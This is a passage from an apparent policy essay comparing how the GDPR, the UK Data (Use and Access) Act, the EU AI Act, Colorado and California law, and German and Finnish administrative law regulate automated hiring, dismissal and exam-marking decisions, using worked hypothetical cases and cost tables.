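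- She knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business with a reviewer who meets these conditions avoids the special rules altogether, but the conditions don't require a business to have a reviewer. SB 947, by contrast, requires a person to verify a dismissal. If a recruiter who met all three conditions had rejected Dana, the rules wouldn't entitle her to advance notice of the software, a chance to opt out or an explanation.

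The law firm Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) interprets the rules as encouraging companies to keep a human critically "in the loop". The National Law Review describes human involvement as an "exception" that spares companies "burdensome compliance activities". It predicts that fairly senior people will do the reviewing, presumably because reviewers need the authority to change decisions.

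Proper review takes a lot of time. Dana's employer rejected 380 of its 400 applicants, and a recruiter who spent five minutes on each rejected application would need about 32 hours. She could instead skim them all in an afternoon. That would fail the second condition, but an outsider would have trouble proving how carefully she had read.

If nobody meets the conditions, Dana has more rights. The employer must tell her beforehand that it uses the technology and what part any human plays. If she asks, it must explain the technology's logic well enough for her to understand how it produced her result, although it may leave out trade secrets. She may not be able to opt out, though, because there are two exceptions. The first applies if the employer lets her appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The second applies if it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job,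 and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Under the second exception, Dana could get an explanation but neither a human decision nor an appeal.

An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions, so it could have covered Dana's ranking even if a careful recruiter made the final decision. A business group, CalChamber (2025), argued that the law allowed opt-outs only for significant decisions made without human involvement. The final definition is close to CalChamber's position. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* also records that businesses assessing the risks of such technology no longer have to evaluate whether it needs human involvement.

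The European and Californian tests can produce different results. Suppose one loan officer reads every file, understands the score and is free to ignore it, but still refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants. He meets California's conditions, but in Europe the score might count as a decision because refusal nearly always follows it. A second officer approves 30 of every 100 low-scoring applicants on a hunch, without opening their files. He fails California's conditions, but in Europe it would be harder to argue that his bank draws strongly on the score.

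### Following bad advice and overruling good advice

Both tests assume that a person who is free to disagree with a machine will do so when she should. Green argues that this assumption is mostly false. He collected 41 laws, proposals and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are solely automated, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He thinks none of these approaches reliably protects people.

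A rule against solely automated decisions has the most obvious weakness, since an official can comply by approving every output without reviewing it. But officials who use their discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges frequently overruled algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

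Where documents call for "meaningful" review, reviewers are expected to understand the system and weigh all the relevant information, much as they are in California. Green cites evidence that training and explicit instructions to check the machine don't eliminate automation bias, people's tendency to defer to automated systems. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public also gave the risk of reoffending more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk assessment.

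Newer research on hiring supports the same conclusion. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington study, tested people screening CVs. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people working without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates, but when they received recommendations from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

That 90% is a maximum, so it doesn't show how often a typical recruiter would follow a biased system. The comparison with people working alone is more informative, because they showed no preference between the groups until the AI supplied one. Hiring unprejudiced reviewers therefore isn't enough to protect applicants. If a fair recruiter would divide 100 interviews equally between two groups, giving 90 to one group would take 40 away from the other.

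If regulators judged reviewers by how often they disagree with the machine, they could favor reviewers who add mistakes. Some guidance already treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Suppose the bank's model gets 5 of every 100 applications wrong. An officer who confirms every decision leaves 5 mistakes. An officer who overrules the model 10 times, correcting 2 mistakes and making 8 new ones, looks more independent but leaves 11.

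Green thinks human review is inherently difficult because organisations adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, he would rather the organisation improved it or stopped using it.

His evidence is strongest for predictions, which nobody can check when the decision is made. But a reviewer can check some of a language model's claims in seconds. If the output lists Dana as having no payroll qualification, the recruiter can look at the CV. In the law school test experiment, explanations helped people with this kind of checking. Green himself mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. So human review may work quite well for facts in a file and badly for a judgement like "6 out of 10".

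Green also argues that human review can put the blame on the wrong people. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said facial recognition hadn't failed, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. They may well have deserved it, but the chief and the companies had made the decisions that gave officers an unreliable system.

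Green proposes institutional oversight instead. A public agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a particular decision, and provide evidence that any planned human review would work. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. No such public process exists for Dana's employer, but a regulator could ask the employer for the same evidence.

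### Helping reviewers think for themselves

The most promising measure Green discusses is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. The recruiter would read Dana's CV and record "interview" or "reject" before the software showed its score. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm. But it removes most of the time savings, because the recruiter has to read each CV as if she had no software. An employer unwilling to do this for all 400 applicants could do it for a random 40 and check how often the score changed the recruiter's mind.

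Software could also help reviewers without recommending a decision, for example by listing Dana's qualifications and dates of employment without scoring them. The recruiter would have no score to defer to, though she could still miss something the list left out. Showing arguments for both answers might also help, as it seemed to in the small experiment with school leavers.

Some agencies require staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval whenever they overrule an algorithm. Green lists this among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. It could stop careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which gives tired reviewers another reason to accept the algorithm's output. Requiring a short reason whether staff agree or disagree would avoid this.

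An organisation can also measure its reviewers' accuracy directly. It could plant 50 rejections it knows are wrong among 1,000 ordinary ones. If a reviewer reverses 10 of the 50, she catches 20% of such errors, and the organisation can then try a different screen layout or a lighter workload. It would also have to count how many correct rejections she reverses. These two figures would be better evidence of the quality of the review than a certificate stating that she has authority and training.

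### People misreport their reasons too

Even a reviewer who really makes the decision may not know why they made it. In an experiment that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers ask people which of two faces they find more attractive, then secretly swap the photographs. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

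It therefore seems unfair to reject a model's explanations for being unfaithful while accepting a loan officer's or a judge's. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence in 2016 partly because the trial court said it would have passed the same one without the risk score. Models proved unreliable at this kind of claim about what they would have decided otherwise, and nobody could check the court's claim by having the judge decide again without having seen the score. Green cites evidence that algorithms change how judges and other people decide without their noticing. He also finds the ruling contradictory, because a risk score can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any sentence.

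The objection is right that a person's explanation of a decision should not automatically be trusted as an account of what caused it. But the causes of a model's decision are easier to test. An auditor can give a model the same application a hundred times with one detail changed, whereas a loan officer would remember the first application and soon guess what the auditor was testing.

But this doesn't make a model's explanation good enough for Leila. If neither a person's explanation nor a model's reliably gives the cause of the decision, she needs some other protection whichever one decides. A defender of human decisions also has to show that a person's stated reason is worth something even when it misstates why they decided as they did.

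### A reason as a public commitment

Suppose the loan officer tells Leila that he refused her because of two missed payments, though her accent may have mattered more. By giving that reason, he still commits himself and the bank to claims that she can challenge without knowing what he was thinking. He is claiming that she missed the payments and that the bank's policy allows him to refuse people for that. If he lent to someone with the same record last week, he must also be able to explain the difference. If his reason fails on any of these points, an appeal can reverse the refusal, and if he made the reason up, the bank can discipline him.

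This reply explains why reasons are useful even though people have poor insight into themselves. It works best when Leila wants to contest an error, and much less well when an officer refuses her on unlawful grounds. An officer who dislikes her religion can usually find a true and respectable reason to refuse her. Each of his reasons might survive an appeal, and only a comparison of many decisions would reveal the discrimination. So the fact that officers can also hide their motives doesn't make the model's failure to mention religion a smaller problem.

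Nothing in the reply requires the person who states the reason to be the one who made the decision. The bank could adopt the model's explanation as its own and make these promises to Leila:

- If the reason rests on a wrong fact, the bank will correct it and decide again.
- If the system would have refused her without the stated reason, the bank will withdraw the letter and give her a better one.
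- The bank will treat other applicants with the same record in the same way, or explain why not.
- A named manager will defend the decision, and an ombudsman can reverse it and penalise the bank.

With these promises in place, it would matter less that a model wrote the letter, just as it matters little whether a judge's assistant drafted part of a judgment the judge has adopted.

The promises could be expensive. If around 7% of a bank's letters were highly misleading, as in the tests described earlier, the bank might be unable to defend about 700 of every 10,000 it sent. The institution that chose the system would bear the cost, which is better than leaving a junior officer to take the blame. A bank that can't afford the promises shouldn't send the letters as if they gave its reasons.

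An institution can't replace everything a human decision-maker offers. Leila can argue with a loan officer, who may realise that he has overlooked something. A model's answer may also change when she argues, but models' answers change for irrelevant reasons, so she can't tell whether it changed because she pointed out a mistake. A criminal defendant may also have a moral claim to the judge's own reasons. For most loans and job applications, a commitment from the institution could come close to what people now get from an official, and would sometimes be better, provided somebody can check whether the institution keeps it.

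### What can each kind of evidence prove?

Checking a decision requires evidence about that particular decision. Four kinds don't depend on anyone's account of their own reasons, and each can prove something different about Leila's refusal.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation computed from explicit rules | Every reason these facts led to a refusal, and which changes would reverse it | Whether the facts are true and the rules fair |
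| Interpretable model | How much each factor raised or lowered her score | Whether a factor stands in for something unlawful |
| Counterfactual audit | Whether a particular change to her application alters the result | Factors that nobody thought of changing |
| Record that allows a rerun | Which data, instructions and version of the model produced the result | Why they produced it |

Explicit rules give the most complete answer, as they did for public housing, but they can't be applied directly to a CV or an essay. One compromise is to have a language model extract facts, such as whether Dana has a payroll qualification, and apply explicit rules to those facts. The employer could then tell her exactly which fact counted against her, and she could check it herself. This works only if the model sticks to facts. If one of the "facts" is that she would fit the role well, the employer is again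 relying on a judgment it can't fully explain.

The bank's original points table is an interpretable model, because anyone could see that Leila lost more points for missed payments than for length of residence. That helps an investigator with time to study the table, but it may not help a busy reviewer, since Green cites a study in which people were worse at detecting and correcting a model's errors when they could see how it worked. An interpretable model also shows how much a factor such as length of residence contributed, but not whether the bank should count it.

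Counterfactual audits are the main option for a language model, but its randomness limits what they can prove about one decision. Suppose the bank reruns Leila's application 100 times unchanged, and the model refuses it 90 times. The bank then deletes her missed payments and reruns it another 100 times, and the model refuses it 15 times. If these rates are accurate, the missed payments made the difference in at least 75 of the 90 refusals, or 83%, because at most 15 would have happened anyway. This is good evidence that the missed payments led to Leila's refusal, but hers could still have been one that would have happened anyway. A system that always gives the same answer to the same application would avoid this uncertainty.

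None of this is possible unless the bank has kept the application exactly as the model received it, along with the instructions, the settings, the version of the model and the output. The bank also needs to still have access to that version. If it rents the model from a company that withdraws it before Leila complains, the bank can still show what the model wrote but can no longer run tests to find out why the model wrote it.

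A human reviewer can't be rerun without the score, but recording her decision before she sees it comes close. If Dana's recruiter entered "interview" before seeing the score and "reject" a moment later, the score very probably changed her mind, even if she later denies it. If she entered "reject" both times, Dana would have been rejected even without the score. Over many applications, these records would also show how much the employer relies on its software. If recruiters switched to the software's choice in 150 of the 200 cases where they had first disagreed with it, the employer could hardly claim that the score was only advice.

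## Which decisions do current laws restrict?

Dana can make her employer show how far it relied on its software only if a law covers the decision. Lawmakers have chosen which decisions to restrict in three main ways. Some consider how seriously a decision affects the person. Others list the fields where stricter rules apply, such as hiring or education. A few consider whether the decision requires judgement or only applying a rule.

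The choice matters a lot in the following three cases. Suppose that each could happen in any of the places discussed below.

- Dana's employer, a private company, rejects her because a model scored her CV too low. Nobody looks at her application.
- Marcus works in the company's call centre. His manager reads a language model's half-page summary of a year of customer complaints and supervisors' notes, then dismisses him without opening any of them.
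- A model, with no human marker, gives a student 14 out of 25 for a history essay in a state exam. She misses the grade her university asked for by one mark.

### Effects that are "similarly significant"

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a solely automated decision only if it has legal effects on the person or "similarly significantly" affects her. Rijo explains that a legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example when an office refuses a social benefit or a company cancels a contract. Similarly significant effects are harder to define. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment and the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as examples. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities consider whether the decision could seriously change a person's circumstances or choices, affect her for a long time, or exclude her from something.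 Most targeted advertising does not meet this threshold.

Dana's rejection is significant enough for the article to apply. So is the essay mark, but only because of its consequences for the student. If she had been safely in the middle of a grade, the same 14 out of 25 would have changed nothing. A practice essay marked by the same model would probably fall outside the article. An exam board can't know in advance which marks will matter, so in practice it would have to treat them all as significant.

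Dismissal ends a contract, so Marcus's case easily meets the threshold. It is harder for him to show that the decision was "solely" automated. The guidelines require more than a "token review", and reading half a page might not meet that standard. After SCHUFA, he could also argue that the summary was the decision itself, if managers at his company nearly always act on such summaries. But that ruling concerned a score, and a court might hesitate to extend it to a page of prose that a manager can interpret in different ways.

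### The attempt to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. It would replace the present right and its exceptions with a rule allowing organisations to take such decisions on the same grounds as those exceptions. Rijo describes this as an attempt to move away from the authorities' reading of the article as a prohibition.

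The more important change concerns the exception for contracts. Under current law, an organisation may automate a decision if that is necessary for entering into a contract, and the authorities interpret "necessary" strictly. Their guidelines give the example of a business that receives tens of thousands of applications and might have no practical way to find suitable candidates without software. Dana's employer received 400, and a recruiter could have reviewed the rejected ones in about 32 hours, so it would be hard to argue that automation was necessary. The Commission's version would apply the exception whether or not a human could have made the decision, so the fact that a recruiter could have done the review would no longer weaken the employer's case.

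The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have rejected this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to Article 22 appeared to be gone from the Council's first compromise text. EDRi welcomed their removal because it thought the changes weakened one of the GDPR's key safeguards. Negotiations continued for months, and by June the draft amended fourteen articles of the GDPR, according to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

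Ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to adopt an earlier version, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Summaries of its GDPR amendments by SCL and the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), discuss personal data, research, access requests and data breaches, but don't mention automated decisions. This suggests the Council still wants to keep the present article, although a summary could omit a minor rewording.

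The Council's position isn't law, so the 2016 wording applies until the EU institutions agree on a change. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), dated 24 November, confirms that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. EU leaders hope to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027.

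The Council's text could also affect how people like Dana find out that a decision was automated. Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, and Rijo describes this as the way most of them discover that a decision was automated. According to Lewis Silkin, the Council's text would let a company treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for instance where someone sends many near-identical requests purely to cause harm. If a campaign group helped all 380 rejected applicants send the same letter, the employer might claim that the requests were abusive. It would have to show that the applicants wanted to harm it, when the more obvious explanation is that they wanted to know why they were rejected.

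### The UK's permission and its exception

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Like the GDPR, these cover only significant decisions, but they let an employer automate a decision like Dana's if it provides the safeguards. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", a test that appears only in guidelines and rulings in the EU. When judging this, organisations must consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, meaning the automated assessment of someone's personal characteristics. That should help Marcus if the summary assessed his conduct and the manager added little.

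The permission doesn't cover decisions that use sensitive data, which remain under restrictions like the old ones. Suppose Dana's CV mentions that she was treasurer of her trade union branch. Union membership is sensitive data, and the restrictions apply even if the decision is only partly based on it. If the model marked her down for it, the employer needed her explicit consent or a legal ground that serves a substantial public interest. The employer may not know whether the permission or the restrictions apply, because models often leave this kind of fact out of their stated reasons. It could find out by rescoring the CV without that line.

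Ministers can also change which decisions are restricted without a new act. They may make regulations that specify whether a particular kind of decision counts as significant, or whether a particular kind of review counts as meaningful human involvement. For example, a regulation could specify whether a manager who reads only a summary is meaningfully involved.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

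The AI Act regulates systems by their intended use. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and each of the three cases is close to one of them. The list includes systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications", to evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and to "evaluate learning outcomes".

High-risk uses are legal. The company that supplies the system must manage the system's risks, document and test it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell those affected that it is being used. These duties don't stop an employer from relying on the system alone, so the Act adds to Article 22 rather than replacing it.

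The list and the GDPR's threshold cover partly different decisions. A model that marks weekly homework is covered by the list because it evaluates learning outcomes, but a single homework mark is unlikely to affect a pupil significantly enough to meet the GDPR's threshold. A lettings platform that blocks a lease seriously affects the tenant, but choosing private tenants isn't on the list. Any part of the platform's system that estimates creditworthiness may still be covered, because credit scoring is listed.

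A listed system can also escape. Under Article 6(3), it isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act describes four situations in which this may hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a reference.
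- It compares decisions with earlier ones to find deviations, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating a document.

The supplier of the software that summarised Marcus's file could claim the exemption for preparatory tasks, since the manager made the assessment. But under Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The supplier has a reasonable case if the summary only lists the complaints with their dates. If it adds that Marcus is "persistently impatient with older customers", the software has evaluated his behaviour at work, which is profiling. A language model might do either from one summary to the next, since the judgements of applicants' fit in the experiment on CV summaries also varied. To have a good claim to the exemption, the supplier would have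 to keep the output to facts and check that it stays that way.

The supplier makes this classification itself, and must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration duty, but it was kept with simpler information requirements, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Without registration, outsiders would have little chance of noticing that a supplier had exempted itself.

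General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because the classification depends on the intended use and their makers rarely intend them for dismissals. If Marcus's manager pasted the file into one, the employer could become responsible for the supplier's duties by putting the chatbot to a high-risk use, which many employers probably don't know.

None of the main duties for the listed uses applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on conditions, but Mondaq reports that the Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date. If an employer buys a CV-ranking tool in December 2026, Article 22 will apply to the employer's decisions, but these duties won't apply for another year.

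### "Materially influence" in Colorado

Colorado's SB 26-189 uses almost the same phrase as the AI Act's exemption, but uses it to define which systems the law covers. Signed in May 2026, it replaced the state's earlier AI law and covers technology that organisations use to "materially influence" consequential decisions. Its duties apply from 1 January 2027. The law still applies when a human makes the decision, if the software materially influenced it. That covers Dana's case, and very probably that of Marcus, whose manager had read only the software's output.

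The law requires less of employers than Article 22 does, and it doesn't forbid any decision. According to Legal 500, an organisation that makes an adverse decision has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the technology's role. The person can then ask for certain personal data, have mistakes corrected and request meaningful human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Dana's employer might argue that reconsidering 380 applications isn't commercially reasonable, but it would be much harder to argue that about one dismissal.

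It is less clear how the law would treat the essay, because a mark is an evaluation and the law covers influence on decisions. If a college in Colorado rejected the student because of her grade, she could argue that the marking model had materially influenced its decision, even though the college had never used the model and might not know it existed.

A court order has made enforcement of Colorado's law uncertain. The US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against the original law in April 2026, and on 27 April the court approved an agreement that limits enforcement. The state's attorney general may not investigate or act on any violation of the original law or its replacement that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to suspend the law. The plaintiff has 28 days to file that request once Colorado adopts its final regulations, which were still in preparation in November.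 If the state adopted them on 1 February 2027, the request would be due by 1 March. If the court then ruled on 1 May, the attorney general could never penalise employers for failing to send notices between January and 15 May. Employers would still have had a legal duty to send them, because the order doesn't invalidate the law.

### California's narrower second attempt

Proskauer's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For The Workplace* (2026) describes an earlier California bill, SB 7, that would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, evaluations, promotions, job assignments and dismissals. The bill would also have protected independent contractors and, in most cases, required employers to tell people before using a system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and that it would require notices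 even for harmless tools.

On 30 September 2026 he signed SB 947, which covers only discipline and termination and takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer "primarily relies" on one, a human must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it.

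The second level would help Marcus. His manager read the software's output and made a choice, so the employer could deny that it had relied solely on software. But the manager hadn't corroborated the output, because he had seen nothing else. To comply, he would have to open the complaints or talk to the supervisors. If he then discovered that three of the five complaints concerned another agent, he could no longer use the summary against Marcus. Every summary leaves something out, so "incomplete" makes sense only if it refers to omissions that could have changed the decision.

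The employer might also dispute whether the law covers a summary. The law defines an automated decision system as one that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". The word "including" suggests that these three are only examples, and condensing a year of notes into half a page of prose surely simplifies them, so a summary probably counts even if it is none of the three. A summary that ended with "termination may be appropriate" would contain a recommendation and would therefore be covered.

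Marcus would also get a separate written notice when he was told of his dismissal. It would have to say that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and whom he could ask about it. He could get a "meaningful, objective description" of his own data that the system used on request, but this wouldn't explain the decision. He might learn that the system processed 61 calls and five complaints without learning which of them led to his dismissal.

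According to the National Law Review, the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to. The $500 civil penalty for violations wouldn't deter a large employer, but public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. Unions can waive the new requirements in a collective agreement that states the waiver clearly and protects workers against algorithmic discrimination.

SB 947 doesn't protect Dana because it doesn't cover hiring, although California's privacy regulations may protect her. It also doesn't protect a driver whom a ride-hailing company removes from its app, if he is a contractor. In the EU, such a removal is a typical Article 22 case. SB 947 doesn't cover an employee's annual rating either, even if a model wrote it and she missed a promotion because of it. If her employer later dismissed her because of that rating, the law would cover the use of the model.

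### Decisions that need no judgement

Rijo traces Article 22 to a French law of January 1978, under which a court decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour couldn't rest solely on automated processing. In 1995, an EU directive generalised the rule and changed the test from the kind of judgement involved to the decision's effect on the person.

German administrative law still restricts automation according to whether a decision requires judgement. Under section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor scope for assessment. An official has discretion if the law lets her choose what to do, for instance if she "may" close a restaurant that has broken hygiene rules. She has scope for assessment if the law leaves it to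 her to judge whether a condition is met, for instance whether a candidate is suitable for a post. A benefit that depends only on age, income and number of children involves neither, so a machine can award it if a legal provision allows this.

Finland adopted a similar rule in 2023. An authority may automate a case if it has determined in advance that nothing in such cases requires individual consideration. People must have written the rules that the system follows, so a language model can't make the decision, however well it performs. A person who gets an automated decision must generally be able to ask the authority to reconsider it, free of charge. The law also allows an official to settle the part of a case that needs judgement and the system to handle the rest. For example, the official might decide that a claimant's illness was a good reason for applying late, and the system would then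 calculate the payment.

Neither country's rule depends on how much is at stake. An authority could automate a pension decision that determines someone's income for 30 years, provided that a formula settles it, but not a €200 grant for "deserving" community projects. An authority can also remove discretion by replacing it with rules. If a hardship fund awarded €200 to anyone with an income below a fixed amount, instead of to anyone in real need, it could automate every case. But people whose need doesn't show up in their income would get nothing. It therefore matters whether an agency can rewrite the criteria alone or needs the legislature's agreement.

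Both laws restrict only fully automated decisions by public authorities. They don't protect Dana, because her employer is a private company. They also don't apply when an official relies on a model's summary, as Marcus's manager did, as long as she formally makes the decision. The laws are strictest about marking the essay. German lawyers treat exam marking as a standard example of scope for assessment, because examiners must weigh how well a student has argued.

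From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer a worker's emotional state, with an exception for safety. The law bans the inference itself, so it applies even if no decision follows or a human reviews the result. If the software that summarised Marcus's calls had described him as "angry" based on his voice, the employer might have broken this law even if it had kept him on.

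### The three cases under each law

The table assumes that no human looked at Dana's CV or the essay, and that Marcus's manager read only the summary.

| Law, and its status in December 2026 | Dana's rejected CV | The summary used to dismiss Marcus | The automated essay mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (in force) | Not allowed unless an exception applies | Outside if the manager's involvement was meaningful, which is doubtful | Not allowed unless an exception applies, because the mark cost her a university place |
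| UK Articles 22A to 22D (in force) | Allowed with safeguards, unless the decision used sensitive data | Outside if his involvement was meaningful, and otherwise allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards, but Ofqual's rules forbid it in England |
| EU AI Act, Annex III (main duties from 2 December 2027) | High-risk | High-risk if the software assessed Marcus, possibly exempt if it only listed facts | High-risk |
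| Colorado SB 26-189 (duties from 1 January 2027, enforcement limited) | Notice, and human review if commercially reasonable | The same, if the summary materially influenced the dismissal | Unclear, because a mark is an evaluation |
| California SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Outside | Not allowed without corroboration, if a summary counts as "simplified output" | Outside |
| German and Finnish administrative law (in force) | Outside, because the employer is private | Outside | Not allowed, because marking takes judgement |

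The essay example shows why these laws should be read together. UK data protection law would let an exam board use a model as the only marker if students could challenge the result, but Ofqual forbids it. Dana has no similar regulator to protect her. If her employer is in England, most of her legal protection, apart from discrimination law, comes from the safeguards in Articles 22A to 22D.

Marcus's position is the least certain, because in most rows the answer depends on how his manager used the summary, and the manager has a strong incentive to say he thought hard about it. SB 947 handles this problem better than the other laws. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the dismissal, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it met the review and notice requirements. It could do that with a record of which complaints the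 manager opened and when. But Marcus would first have to find out that the summary existed, and an employer that denies having relied on it will not have sent him the notice.

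## Should restrictions cover every decision or only high-risk ones?

None of these laws is meant to cover every decision that software makes about people. Most apply to decisions with serious effects, because restrictions cost money and a rule for every decision could cost more than it saved. Supporters of wider rules reply that a decision that looks minor can turn out to matter a lot, and that the organisations using AI often get to say which decisions are minor.

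### The case for narrow rules

Governor Newsom argued for narrow rules when he vetoed SB 7, the broader forerunner of California's SB 947. He objected to imposing "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). An innocuous tool might be a program that reminds managers when annual reviews are due. If Marcus's employer had to send him a notice about this and 20 similar programs, he would probably stop reading the notices and miss the one about the software that summarised his file.

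Newsom agreed that employers can harm workers with unregulated automation, but he wanted the law to target misuse. SB 7 would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the main data for automated employment decisions. According to HR Dive, he worried that employers could lose "a potentially valuable tool for rewarding high-performing employees", and he preferred a ban on using customer reviews unfairly. He also wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations worked before adding to them.

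State senator Choi (2025) also objected, in the letter *Veto Request*, that the bill regulated "even low-risk applications" and decisions in which a human was involved. CalChamber (2025), which represents businesses that would have had to comply, praised the veto and asked for a "targeted" approach.

The principle behind these complaints is proportionality. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that a government's demands should match the risk, so that organisations can afford to comply and still innovate. It recommends thresholds as a standard way to do this, and mentions that American businesses with revenue below $500,000 a year are exempt from some record-keeping duties. The report is about the most powerful AI models, not decisions about people, but the principle applies to both. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a simple version with two tiers. Humans would have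 to intervene in high-risk fields, while users in low-risk fields could rely on AI after reading disclaimers and information about it.

### A million refunds and a thousand grants

Suppose a train company uses a model to decide a million refund claims a year, and a council uses one to decide a thousand applications for home insulation grants. Both models wrongly refuse 2% of the people who apply. A wrong refusal costs a passenger £5 and a grant applicant £5,000.

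| | Train refunds | Insulation grants |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 20,000 | 20 |
| Total harm | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Cost of reviewing every decision at £3 each | £3,000,000 | £3,000 |
| Harm prevented by a £20,000 audit that halves the errors | £50,000 | £50,000 |

The total harm is the same for refunds and grants, but reviewing every decision makes sense only for grants. The average harm per refund decision is 10p (2% of £5), so a £3 review would cost more than it saved even if the reviewers caught every mistake. The average harm per grant decision is £100. Reviewing every grant decision would pay for itself if it prevented just one of the 20 errors, provided the reviewers didn't add new ones.

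The audit saves £30,000 more than it costs in both cases, because its cost doesn't depend on the number of decisions. A law that applied only to high-stakes decisions would therefore not require an audit of the refunds, even though it would be worthwhile. The train company is unlikely to pay for one voluntarily, since it keeps £5 whenever its model wrongly refuses a claim.

This supports different tests for different duties. A duty to review individual cases should depend on how much is at stake in each, while a duty to audit should depend on the total harm the system could do. A small bus company with 10,000 refund claims and the same error rate would cause £1,000 of harm, so it would be unreasonable to make the company spend £20,000 on an audit. If the company bought its model from a supplier with a hundred similar customers, the supplier could pay for one audit that covered them all.

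Total losses also don't show how badly each person is harmed. Most passengers would hardly notice losing £5, but a family without a grant might spend the winter in a cold house. So the grant applicants deserve more protection than the passengers, even though the totals are equal.

### Who decides which decisions are high-risk?

*Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports that the appliedAI Institute for Europe examined more than 100 AI systems and classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but couldn't classify the other 40%. This uncertainty weakens an argument that the paper attributes to supporters of risk-based rules, that such rules give companies a clearer idea of how to comply.

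Better guidance could settle some of the unclear cases, but it would help less where the stakes depend on the person. If a model delays a benefit payment by three days, a claimant with savings may not notice, while another may miss a rent payment. The benefits office could treat all delays as serious, but a law that treated every kind of decision this way would no longer cover only high-risk ones.

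Organisations also have a reason to choose the lower risk category. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites the legal scholar Ebers, who argues that the EU AI Act's categories are inflexible and that suppliers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. The paper adds that no major framework gives a measurable definition of "acceptable risk". A supplier could therefore call a 2% error rate acceptable, and a regulator would have no agreed figure to compare it with.

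New York City's Local Law 144 regulates hiring algorithms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. If an employer commissions no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that the law doesn't apply.

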